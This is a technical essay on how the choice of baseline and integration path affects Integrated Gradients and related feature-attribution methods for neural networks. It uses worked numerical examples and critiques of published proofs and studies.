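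Models that learn by filling in blanks use a mask token to stand for a hidden word, which is close to the idea of a missing feature. But training usually hides only a small share of the words in a text, so a baseline made entirely of masks is still unfamiliar to the model. A model that later learns another task, such as sorting reviews, may see no masks while learning it. Many models that generate text one token at a time have no mask token.

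### Tables

Each column in a table has its own meaning, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that zero often has a special one. A common alternative to a zero baseline is the mean of each column, which is useful when people want to know how a case differs from the average.

The mean of a column can still be misleading. If five applicants earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 960,000 euros, their mean income is 220,000. Four of the five earn far less than this baseline, so their income would count against them in any model where income raises the score. The median, 40,000, is closer to a typical applicant's income.

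Neither the mean nor the median guarantees a realistic case, because both treat the columns separately. If a column records home ownership as 0 or 1, its mean might be 0.37, a value no real person has. Its median is normally 0 or 1, but the medians of all the columns together may still form an unusual combination, such as a typical age with a number of children that is rare at that age.

The model's output at the mean input can also differ from its mean output. Suppose F(x) = x², and x is −1 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. The mean input is 0, where the output is 0, but the output is 1 in every case. A user who wants to explain a departure from the average prediction should therefore compare the model's output at the mean input with that average.

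A real comparison case avoids impossible combinations. A lender could compare a rejected applicant with one it narrowly approved, and the attributions would explain the difference between the two decisions. But the approved applicant's peculiarities also affect the attributions. If that applicant has an unusually long credit history, the rejected applicant's history may look like a serious weakness even if its length is normal.

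### Signals and physical fields

For recordings and maps, the usual candidates for the reference input are zero, noise and the mean state. When developers have subtracted the mean from the data, zero and the mean state are the same.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared zero and noise as baselines for IG. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They took an existing dataset of 140 people, half of them with major depression, and trained a network to recognise the patients from two-second segments of 19 channels. Its average accuracy was 91.4%. They then applied IG with 100 steps to 4,000 segments.

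Šarčević and Frid's zero baseline represents the absence of a signal. Their noise baseline has the same mean and variance as the training data, so it is about as strong as a real recording but has none of its rhythms. The two baselines gave similar rankings of the channels. Šarčević and Frid measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They describe the values as "consistently high" but don't state them in the text.

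This is weaker support for the zero baseline than it may seem. Before comparing the rankings, Šarčević and Frid averaged the absolute attributions over time, segments and people, leaving one number per channel. Two baselines could therefore produce attributions that differ in sign or timing and still give the same ranking. The paper also describes the comparison inconsistently, with Gaussian noise in the methods section and subject-specific baselines in the results section.

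The same study shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a baseline from that of a method. Deep SHAP's ranking had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods' rankings, which Šarčević and Frid attribute to how Deep SHAP works. But Deep SHAP used 40 random training segments as its baseline, while IG used zero or noise. In the climate study, where Deep SHAP and IG shared a baseline, Mamalakis and colleagues found almost identical results. The baseline is probably not the whole explanation, because another method, which shuffles real segments, had a tau of 0.89 with IG.

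The mean state suits physical fields because scientists already describe weather and climate as departures from an average. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend it for highlighting features whose deviation from the average matters to the prediction. Their four maps showed that other baselines are just as legitimate for other scientific questions.

However, a baseline very similar to the input can leave little difference in output to explain. The network's estimates for 2022 and 2025 differed by 0.3 °C, only about four times its average error of about 0.07 °C on the test data. The attributions for this comparison therefore deserve less confidence than those for the comparison with 2070–2100, where the estimates differed by 2.6 °C.

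Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers have less need for several baselines, because the classes already supply the alternatives, and that a single baseline without any signal should be enough. That is reasonable if a radiologist wants to know why a network detects a tumour in a scan. But if she wants to know why the score has risen since last year, the natural baseline is last year's scan of the same patient, even though the model is a classifier.

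### Baselines on the decision boundary

The user can let the model's output determine the baseline instead of choosing an input to represent absence. Morasso and colleagues define an optimal baseline as the point on the decision boundary, within the range of the data, that is closest to the input.

The search procedure for boundary points works for two classes. It starts from an example and moves towards a random example of the class the model doesn't predict. The size of the move depends on how far the model's output is from 0.5, so an output of 0.9 leads to a first step of 40% of the way. It repeats these steps, changing direction whenever the predicted class changes, until the output is close enough to 0.5. After collecting many boundary points this way, the user picks the one nearest to the input.

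Morasso and colleagues offer a proof that the search stops only on the boundary, but this doesn't show that it always reaches the boundary. Their procedure can shrink the steps to prevent endless loops, and if the steps shrink too quickly, the search can stall before it gets there.

Morasso and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, including 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. The networks were 97.9% to 99.5% accurate, and the boundary points agreed well with those from existing tools wherever those tools worked. There is less evidence about the attributions. In individual examples, the nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign of accuracy, but they report no measure of how well the attributions recovered the 53 informative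 features.

In a linear model, the positive signs follow from the geometry alone. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income minus debt, in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores above 0. An applicant who earns 50 and owes 30 scores 20, as does one who earns 20 and owes nothing.

| Applicant (income, debt) | Nearest boundary point | Attributions from that point | Attributions from (0, 0) |
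|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 30) | (40, 40) | +10, +10 | +50, −30 |
| (20, 0) | (10, 10) | +10, +10 | +20, 0 |

The point (0, 0) is also on the boundary, so both baselines are neutral. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, the two applicants receive the same explanation, although one has a large debt and the other has none. In any linear model, the line from the nearest boundary point to the input is parallel to the weight vector, so feature i's share of the total is wᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared weights. These shares are the same for every input, so they describe the model more than the applicant.

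Which boundary point is nearest also depends on the units. If the lender records debt in units of 500 euros instead of 1,000, the first applicant's nearest boundary point has an income and a debt of 34,000 euros each. The attributions change from 10 and 10 to 16 and 4, although the model and the applicant are the same. The change comes from the rule for choosing the baseline, since units don't affect IG once the baseline is fixed.

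Requiring the baseline to stay within the data also makes it harder to find a neutral one. When a model separates two classes well, the decision boundary probably runs through a region with few real examples. A point halfway between two photographs of different objects may be neutral for the network without looking like a photograph of anything.

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review, uses the closest adversarial example as the baseline, meaning the nearest input that the model assigns to a different class. The argument for it is that a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the slope at the input describes only the piece containing that input, which may be far from the boundary that decides the class. Starting the path at the boundary brings the relevant slopes into the calculation.

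The closest adversarial example is almost exactly the kind of baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. For an image, it can look the same as the original, so it carries nearly all of the original's signal. The attributions then show which tiny changes would change the decision. That is useful for studying how fragile a prediction is, but it explains little about why the network recognised the object.

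### Maximum-entropy and learned baselines

Tan's maximum-entropy baseline extends the idea of neutrality to any number of classes. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities p₁, …, p_K over K classes:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of the model's predicted class probabilities is 0 when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. An optimiser can search for a maximum-entropy baseline by starting from some image and repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. With two classes, the result is a point on the decision boundary.

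The main objection is that entropy measures only the output. The optimiser could start from a photograph of a microscope and make small changes until the network is undecided, and the microscope would still be visible in the baseline. Different starting images can also lead to different baselines with the same entropy. Equal probabilities are not always the right neutral prediction either, as the rare disease example showed.

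For very simple networks, one can work backwards from the neutral output to the input without a search. Morasso and colleagues describe how Izzo and colleagues tried this by inverting a single-layer network, and object that the method doesn't extend to deeper ones.

A learned baseline generalises the search. The user defines a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate meets the requirements, and uses an optimiser to find the input that minimises it. The loss could combine the distance from a neutral output with a penalty for being unlike the training data. This makes the trade-off between neutrality and realism explicit, but the user still has to set the penalty's weight, and a different weight gives a different baseline.

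All of these computed baselines also depend on the model, which causes problems that a fixed baseline avoids. Linearity no longer holds, because two models and their average may each have a different baseline. If a bank retrains its credit model every month, an applicant's attributions can change because the baseline has moved, even if the model treats that applicant exactly as before.

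## Averaging over many reference inputs

Any single baseline has peculiarities that affect the attributions, such as the colour of a uniform image or one applicant's unusually long credit history. Averaging the attributions over many baselines reduces the influence of each baseline. The user then chooses a probability distribution over baselines, called the reference distribution, instead of a single baseline.

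### The general formula

Call the reference distribution Q. The averaged attribution to feature i is the expected IG attribution for a baseline X' drawn at random from Q:

Aᵢ(x) = E_Q[IGᵢ(x, X')]

For each baseline, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(X'). Averaging over Q gives the new total:

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) = F(x) − E_Q[F(X')]

The attributions now explain the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baselines.

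If Q puts all its probability on one input, the formula gives ordinary IG. If Q puts half on a black image and half on a white one, it gives an average that, according to Lundstrom and colleagues, a TensorFlow tutorial uses to deal with the blind spot for black pixels. If Q is the distribution of the training data, it gives Expected Gradients.

In a linear model, the averaged attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − E_Q[X'ᵢ]), the same as with a single baseline at the mean of Q. Averaging over black and white baselines is then equivalent to using a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero attribution instead of black ones. In a deep network the two can differ, because the gradients along the path from black differ from those along the path from white. A black pixel still gets zero attribution from the black baseline, so its average attribution is half of what the white baseline alone would give it.

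The baselines can also come from a group with a specific meaning in the field, such as background events in particle physics. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work by Bardhan and colleagues, who found that averaging over these events can give more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed Expected Gradients for use during training. They wanted to penalise a network for undesirable attributions, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. This requires computing new attributions at every training step, and IG would add 20 to 300 gradient computations each time.

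Averaging over many baselines makes this worse if each baseline needs its own integral. With 100 baselines and 50 points on each line, one explanation takes 5,000 gradient computations. Erion and colleagues avoid this by sampling the baseline and the point on the line together:

1. Draw a training example x' at random.
2. Draw a number t at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the slopes at x' + t(x − x') and multiply each by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
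4. Repeat k times and average the results.

Each draw needs one gradient computation. Erion and colleagues found that one draw (k = 1) is enough during training, because the random errors average out over many examples and steps. They used 100 draws for the attribution maps they displayed.

Averaging over randomly drawn baselines adds sampling noise, even for a linear model. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every 1,000 euros of income, and incomes in the training data have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. With a fixed baseline, IG gives the exact attribution in a single step. With Expected Gradients, the attribution to income has a standard error of 2 points after 100 draws and about 0.9 after 500.

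Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored higher on 17 of them, usually by about 2%. They report a p-value of 0.00007 from a test that assumes the 18 measures are independent, but all of them use the same kind of data. Many of the measures also hide features by replacing them with average or resampled values, which may favour a method whose baselines come from the data.

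### The training data as a comparison

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee introduce the idea of a distribution of baselines, then ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" They argue for using the training data because supervised learning already assumes a distribution that produces the inputs, so that distribution can also represent not knowing a feature's value. But this still compares the input with a particular dataset, and the result depends on which examples it contains.

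An example from Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, shows how much. A removal firm's model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter, so F is the product of two features that are each 0 or 1. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Merrick and Taly study Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can change, but for a product of two features IG gives the same numbers. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, and the attributions are:

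| Reference distribution | Average output | Attribution to "male" | Attribution to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (Expected Gradients) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Men who don't lift well | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Women who lift well | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nine in ten applicants are men, so being male rarely distinguishes this applicant from a random one, and his sex receives an attribution of only 0.05. An auditor who saw only the first row could conclude that sex hardly affects the model's output, even though the model never recommends a woman. The last row is much more useful for the auditor's question, but the woman it uses as a reference does not appear in the data.

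A broad distribution can also change the question being answered when the problem already has a definite baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that run a forecast twice and want to know which inputs caused the change. The natural baseline is the first run's input. With a broader distribution, the attributions would explain how the second forecast differs from an average forecast rather than from the first one.

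### Averaging over neutral predictions

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, proposes deriving the distribution from one standard question: why did the model make this prediction rather than a neutral one? The neutral prediction, f₀, is the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. Hentschel uses the average outcome for regression and the overall frequency of each class for classification. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of patients, the neutral probability of disease is therefore 0.02.

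For classifiers, Hentschel explains logits instead of probabilities. Logits are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. This conversion can saturate. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so Hentschel first subtracts the average logit from each one. For the patient whose predicted risk is 0.3, the gap of 0.28 in probability becomes a gap of 1.52 in the centered logit.

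Many inputs can produce the neutral prediction, and Hentschel averages over the realistic ones. In theory, Q is the distribution of the data restricted to inputs where F(X') = f₀. In practice, hardly any observed input has exactly that output, so each training example receives a weight that falls as its prediction moves away from f₀:

weight ∝ exp(−½ · ((F(x') − f₀)/τ)²)

The bandwidth τ determines how quickly the weights fall. Suppose the neutral house price is 200,000 euros and τ is 5,000. Before normalisation, a house with a predicted price of 200,000 has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0.61 at 205,000, 0.14 at 210,000 and 0.0003 at 220,000. Hentschel suggests setting τ so that about 5% of the examples have predictions within τ of f₀. A final step changes the weights as little as possible to make the weighted average prediction exactly f₀.

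For every baseline distribution whose average output is f₀, the averaged attributions sum to the same total, F(x) − f₀. Attributions from another baseline can therefore differ from those of Hentschel's method in their total, or only in how that total is divided among the features.

Hentschel's synthetic example shows both. The model is F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and the two features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is only 1. For the input (3, 1), where F = 5, the formulas and averages that Hentschel reports give:

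| Baselines | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All data (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neutral inputs (Hentschel) | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

The average input gives the wrong total for Hentschel's question, since the neutral prediction is 2, not 1. Expected Gradients gives the right total but divides it differently, because inputs with neutral predictions tend to have a higher x₂ than the data as a whole. More samples would not remove this difference. Expected Gradients also needs nearly four times as many baselines for the same precision here, because attributions vary more across all the data than across neutral inputs.

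On real data, Expected Gradients and Hentschel's method agreed closely on which features matter overall, but less on individual cases. Hentschel trained a network on small images of handwritten digits and explained its predictions for 540 test images. The average importance of each pixel under Hentschel's method had a correlation of 0.99 with the Expected Gradients average, but only about 0.75 with the black-baseline average. In individual images, Hentschel's method and Expected Gradients chose the same most important pixel only 55% of the time. Hentschel's method also lost most of its advantage in precision, as Expected Gradients needed only about 8% more baselines to match it.

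Hentschel also trained a network to predict the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The network predicted a price about 6% lower for the average-feature baseline than for the neutral one. Hentschel's method and Expected Gradients gave feature importances that had a correlation of 0.996 over the whole test set, though the most important feature differed for 17% to 20% of the houses, depending on the baselines compared. Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with Hentschel's method and 18.7 seconds with Expected Gradients. Most of the speedup comes from using about 120 baselines instead of 1,000. Expected Gradients would also be faster with 120, but its results would be noisier.

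None of these comparisons shows that Hentschel's attributions are more correct. They measure how far the other attributions are from Hentschel's, so the differences are errors only for someone asking about the neutral prediction.

### Whether the neutral question is canonical

Hentschel calls this question canonical but accepts that other questions need other distributions. Accepted applications are the natural baselines for explaining why a bank rejected an application, and other girls are the natural baselines for explaining why a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from what is normal for girls. Hentschel calls such questions contextual because they add information to the benchmark.

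However, *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask about a prediction already have another outcome in mind. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan, and comparing her prediction with the average may not tell her.

The neutral prediction also contains information, because it depends on the choice of population. A disease may affect 2% of the general population but 20% of the patients at a specialist clinic. Tan would instead make all classes equally likely, and argues that "neutral" is ambiguous because a baseline can be uninformative with respect to people, the data or the model. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) aimed for a neutral score of 0.5, halfway between a clear yes and a clear no. Its baseline was a molecule with all features at zero, and the model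 gave it that score only after the researchers added examples of it to the training data.

Hentschel's general rule is to use the best constant prediction, which depends on how one measures errors. It is the mean for squared errors and the median for absolute errors. For the five incomes in the earlier example, the mean is 220,000 euros and the median is 40,000 euros.

There may also be no neutral inputs to average over. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the data may contain no case with the average output. For example, a fraud detector might give every transaction a score near 0 or near 1. Hentschel's method would still run, because it requires only that f₀ lies between the lowest and highest predictions, but it would mix confident predictions of both kinds.

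Something similar probably happened with the digits. The network was 98.1% accurate and usually confident, so few images could have had nearly neutral scores for all ten digits at once. Yet the weights were spread over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images. Many of these were probably clear digits whose scores offset one another. Hentschel acknowledges that the weights concentrate less around neutral predictions as the number of classes grows.

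The proposal therefore gives a precise answer to one reasonable question, and Hentschel presents it "not as a replacement for all existing baselines". The user still has to choose which question to ask. Sarpong and Commey likewise conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report the reference they used.

### Baselines from the line itself

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages over baselines without using other data. It starts with an ordinary baseline x' and draws further baselines from the straight line between x' and x. Each one is x' + s(x − x'), where s is a random number between 0 and 1.

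The average turns out to be a single weighted integral. A baseline at position s covers only the part of the line from s to the input, so the slope at position t counts only if s ≤ t. If G(t) is the probability that s ≤ t, averaging over s gives:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(t) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + t(x − x')) dt

If all positions are equally likely, G(t) = t, so the weight on the slope rises linearly from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the input. This is a case of path-weighted IG, an earlier method in which the user chooses any non-negative weights for the points on the line. Because of this equivalence, the calculation needs no random sampling and takes no more computation than ordinary IG.

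By the general formula, the attributions now sum to F(x) minus the average output along the line, instead of F(x) − F(x'). In the earlier ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line, then stays at 1. The average output is 0.75, so the feature's attribution is 0.25 instead of 1. The weighting reduces the influence of the early part of the line, where a saturating model's output changes most.

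Kamalov and colleagues also prove that, when all positions are equally likely, the method reduces the variance caused by noisy slopes to a third of IG's. The proof assumes that the noise is independent from point to point, and simulations with three simple functions agree with it. But the attributions shrink too. For a linear function they halve, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of IG's, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution than with IG.

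Nor does the method remove the first baseline's blind spot, because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is still in front of the integral.

### How averaging hides disagreement

Averaging can also produce a zero that none of the individual baselines gives. For F = x₁ · x₂ and the input (1, 1), suppose Q contains the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) with equal probability:

| Baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
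|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0 | 1 |

The averages sum to the correct total, but the average for x₁ is zero because x₁ raises the output in one comparison and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The single baseline (1, 0) gives the same attributions, though there x₁ gets zero because it does not change. A zero average can therefore also mean that a feature's attributions from different baselines cancelled out.

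Expected Gradients can easily give income an attribution close to zero, even when the model relies on it heavily. If an applicant's income is near the middle of the training data, the positive attributions from baselines with lower incomes roughly cancel the negative ones from those with higher incomes.

The simplest remedy is to report the spread of the attributions as well as their average. In the table, the attributions to x₁ have a standard deviation of 0.5. The confidence intervals that Merrick and Taly propose measure how precisely the sample estimates the average, not how much the attributions vary. With enough draws, the interval for x₁ becomes very narrow around zero, while the standard deviation stays at 0.5. Plotting the individual attributions, or averaging them separately for poorer and richer baselines, would show the disagreement directly.

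Averaging the absolute attributions gives x₁ an importance of 0.5, but the averages no longer add up to the gap. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives 0, but only with enough samples. With one random baseline the result is always 0.5, and with two it is 0.25 on average. Hentschel warns that small samples inflate importance rankings in this way.

### Which properties carry over

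Lundstrom and colleagues examine how IG's properties change when a distribution of baselines replaces the single baseline. Implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and affine scale invariance carry over directly. For example, if an unused feature gets zero attribution under every baseline, its average attribution is also zero.

Four other properties need new definitions:

- *Completeness* now means that the attributions sum to F(x) − E_Q[F(X')].
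- *Sensitivity* applies when the baselines differ from the input in only one feature. That feature must receive a non-zero attribution if the average output over the baselines differs from F(x).
- *Symmetry-preserving* requires equal attributions for two interchangeable features with equal input values only if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged.
- *Non-decreasing positivity* forbids negative attributions if the output never falls along any path from a baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. This must now hold for every baseline in the distribution.

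Erion and colleagues state that Expected Gradients preserves symmetry because IG does, but this is guaranteed only if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of reference inputs unchanged. In the hiring example, the model treats the two features identically and both equal 1, but they receive 0.05 and 0.45 because men are more common than good lifters among the applicants.

Hentschel's proposal does not satisfy linearity, and neither do other baselines computed from the model, because each model has its own neutral inputs. The synthetic example is the sum of two models, (x₁ − 1)² and x₂. When Hentschel's method explains the two models separately at the input (3, 1), it attributes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. When it explains their sum, it attributes 2.44 and 0.56. Expected Gradients gives 2 and 1 in both cases.

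## The original argument for the straight line and its gaps

Once the user has fixed the baseline, the path determines each feature's share of the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. For some models every path gives the same shares, so the user doesn't need a reason to prefer the straight line.

### When the path matters

Suppose the output is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The slope in feature i then depends only on feature i, and integrating it along any path gives

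Aᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ)

Even if the feature reverses direction along the path, the extra movements cancel out. This group includes linear models and a credit scorecard that adds points for age, income and debts, however irregular the points for each are.

The path matters when features interact, so that the slope in one feature depends on the value of another. Take a model with two features and draw the paths with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical one. Suppose two paths both rise from the baseline to the input, one above the other. At any given value of x₁ the upper path has a higher x₂, so the slope with respect to x₁ may differ between the paths. The mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how fast that slope changes as x₂ rises. Adding it up from the lower path to the upper one gives the difference in slope at that x₁, and adding up these differences over all values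 of x₁ gives

A₁(upper path) − A₁(lower path) = ∬ ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₁ dx₂

where the integral covers the area between the paths. The attribution to x₂ differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the total is fixed.

For F = x₁ · x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference is the area between the paths. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution to x₁ is the area under the curve, and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it.

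Suppose a credit model gives the baseline applicant a score of 10 and the actual applicant a score of 70. Changing only income to its actual value gives a score of 30, and changing only debts gives 20. Income therefore receives an attribution of 20 if it changes first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if it changes last (from 20 to 70). The difference of 30 is the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the two applicants, and it can be computed from four runs of the model as 70 − 30 − 20 + 10. If the interaction has the same sign throughout the rectangle, every monotone path gives income an attribution between 20 and 50. A difference of zero is less informative, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

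Paths that reverse direction have no such limits. Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square n times and then takes the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each loop encloses an area of 1, so for the function x₁ · x₂, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n. After ten loops they are 10.5 and −9.5, which still add up to 1.

The area formula assumes a smooth function. In a network built from ReLUs and linear layers, the mixed derivative is zero inside every linear piece, but the attributions still depend on the path because the gradient jumps at the boundaries between pieces.

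### The argument and its symmetry proof

Sundararajan and colleagues call the straight line canonical. Their argument has three premises:

1. The line is "the simplest path that one can define mathematically".
2. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
3. Among path methods, only the one that uses the straight line preserves symmetry.

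Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output. Suppose a model adds x₁ and x₂ and converts the sum into a probability. If both features are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, they play the same role, and it would be odd to give one more credit than the other.

The symmetry proof starts with a path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) that isn't straight. Because the path isn't straight, one feature must be ahead of another at some point. The next step is to construct a symmetric function for which this lead produces unequal attributions.

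For example, on the path (t, t²), x₁ is ahead of x₂ everywhere between the endpoints. The area under the path is ⅓ and the area above it is ⅔, so for F = x₁ · x₂, x₁ gets an attribution of ⅓ and x₂ gets ⅔, even though the two features are interchangeable in F and both go from 0 to 1. The lagging feature gets more credit because more of its change happens when the other feature is already large.

The product alone would not rule out every curved path, because the areas on the two sides of the diagonal can cancel if x₁ is larger for the first half and x₂ for the second. The proof therefore picks a stretch of the path on which one feature is larger throughout. Both features equal some value a at the start of the stretch and b at the end. The constructed function changes only on this stretch, where it equals (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a).

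The 2017 definition of this function contains a mistake. It sets the function to 0 whenever the smaller of the two values is at most a, and to (b − a)² whenever the larger is at least b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, both rules apply at (0.1, 0.9), where one gives 0 and the other 0.16. Lerma and Lucas point to this region in a footnote and replace the function with a product of two identical one-feature functions, each of which is 0 up to a, rises steadily until b and then stays flat. Their formula mistakenly sets the flat part to b instead of b − a, but with that corrected, the proof works for monotone paths.

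### Simplicity depends on the scale

A path that is straight on one scale is usually curved on another. Let F = x₁ · x₂ again, with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), so the gap is 7. The straight line gives 4.5 to x₁ and 2.5 to x₂. If the model instead takes the logarithms of the two features and computes the same output from them, the straight line between the logarithms gives 4.67 to x₁ and 2.33 to x₂.

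Developers often take logarithms of features such as income, where a few values are far larger than the rest. Which path is simplest then depends on a decision they made for other reasons. Simplicity is still a sensible reason to make the straight line the default, because it makes results easy to compute and reproduce, but it doesn't show that the attributions from other paths are wrong.

### What Friedman's theorem covers

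The premise that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms comes from the economics of cost sharing. Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive cost-sharing methods can be written as sums of path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues specify that the cost must be zero when nobody demands anything, must never fall when an agent demands more, and must have slopes that vary continuously. The baseline must always be zero demand, and no agent's share can be negative. Under these conditions, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over monotone paths.

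The theorem therefore covers averages over paths as well as single paths. In an earlier working paper, Friedman describes the methods as "possibly infinite" combinations of path methods. If two paths satisfy the axioms, so does the average of their attributions. In the purchasing example, averaging the orders that start with quantity and with the exchange rate gives 9.5 to quantity, 60.5 to price and 16 to the exchange rate, which again sum to 86. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that other methods satisfy all their axioms once averages are allowed.

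The theorem's conditions cause more problems, because a network's attributions, unlike cost shares, can be negative. Friedman's theorem requires nonnegative shares, and this requirement excludes paths on which a feature reverses direction.

Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with F = x₁ · x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path takes a detour around three sides of the unit square:

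- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0. The output stays at 0, so neither feature receives anything.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1. The output rises to 1, and x₁ receives 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls while x₁ is 1. The output falls back to 0, and x₂ receives −1.

The detour gives attributions of 1 and −1. Every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps x₂ at 0 and gives both features zero attribution, so no average of monotone paths produces these values. Yet the detour satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, which contradicts the claim that only averages of monotone paths satisfy all four.

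Perhaps "path methods" should include paths that reverse direction. The 2017 text describes paths that "monotonically interpolate" between baseline and input, but its formal definition only requires a smooth path. Lundstrom and colleagues leave this broader version of the claim as a conjecture, and add that the paths' length would need a limit because otherwise the average might not exist. For example, suppose we choose a path with 2 anticlockwise loops with probability ½, 4 clockwise loops with probability ¼, 8 anticlockwise loops with probability ⅛, and so on. For F = x₁ · x₂, the paths alternately add 1 to the average attribution to x₁ and subtract 1 from it, so the sum does not converge.

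Part of the premise holds without any theorem about paths. Lundstrom and colleagues show that, for differentiable functions, linearity and dummy force the attribution to feature i to depend only on the baseline, the input, and the function's slope in feature i. If two functions have the same slope in feature i everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on that feature. The difference therefore gives feature i zero attribution by dummy, and the two functions give it equal attributions by linearity. This is a good argument for using slopes, but it doesn't determine where to measure them.

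Lundstrom and colleagues found the same misuse of cost-sharing results in two later uniqueness arguments, including one by Sundararajan and Najmi. They also repaired the claim about averages of monotone paths by adding non-decreasing positivity to the axioms.

### What symmetry leaves open

Even among single monotone paths, the straight line is not the only one that satisfies symmetry. The proof covers a path on which all features start at 0 and end at 1. Lerma and Lucas point out that the symmetry requirement does not apply to two features with different baseline values or different input values.

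Suppose four pixels are black in the baseline, and in the image two have a brightness of 0.3 and two have 0.8. Symmetry requires the two darker pixels to brighten together, and likewise the two brighter ones. But it allows the brighter pair to do most of its brightening before the darker pair does.

Lerma and Lucas give a formula for a path that exploits this freedom. For two features it takes the straight line and adds a bend to each coordinate:

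γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + t(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) + t(t − 1) · c · sgn(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), with c = (x'₁ − x'₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²

Here sgn is +1 if the feature rises, −1 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't change. The path generally bends unless the two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, in which case c is 0 and the path is straight, as symmetry requires.

From (0, 0) to (1, 2), c is 1 and the path is (t², t² + t). Halfway through, at t = ½, it has reached (0.25, 0.75), whereas the straight line would be at (0.5, 1). For F = x₁ · x₂ the attributions are

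A₁ = ∫₀¹ (t² + t) · 2t dt = ½ + ⅔ = 7/6

A₂ = ∫₀¹ t² · (2t + 1) dt = ½ + ⅓ = 5/6

The straight line gives 1 to each feature. The difference of 1/6 is the area between the curve and the line.

Lerma and Lucas say that the sign function keeps their paths monotone, but this isn't true for all endpoints. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), c is 4 and the first coordinate is 4t² − 3t, which falls to about −0.56 before rising to 1. Scaling down the bend fixes this, for example by replacing c with c/(1 + c) times the smaller of the two features' changes. The first coordinate then becomes 0.8t² + 0.2t and the second 0.8t² + 2.2t. Both rise throughout, and the path is still curved, so it still works as a counterexample.

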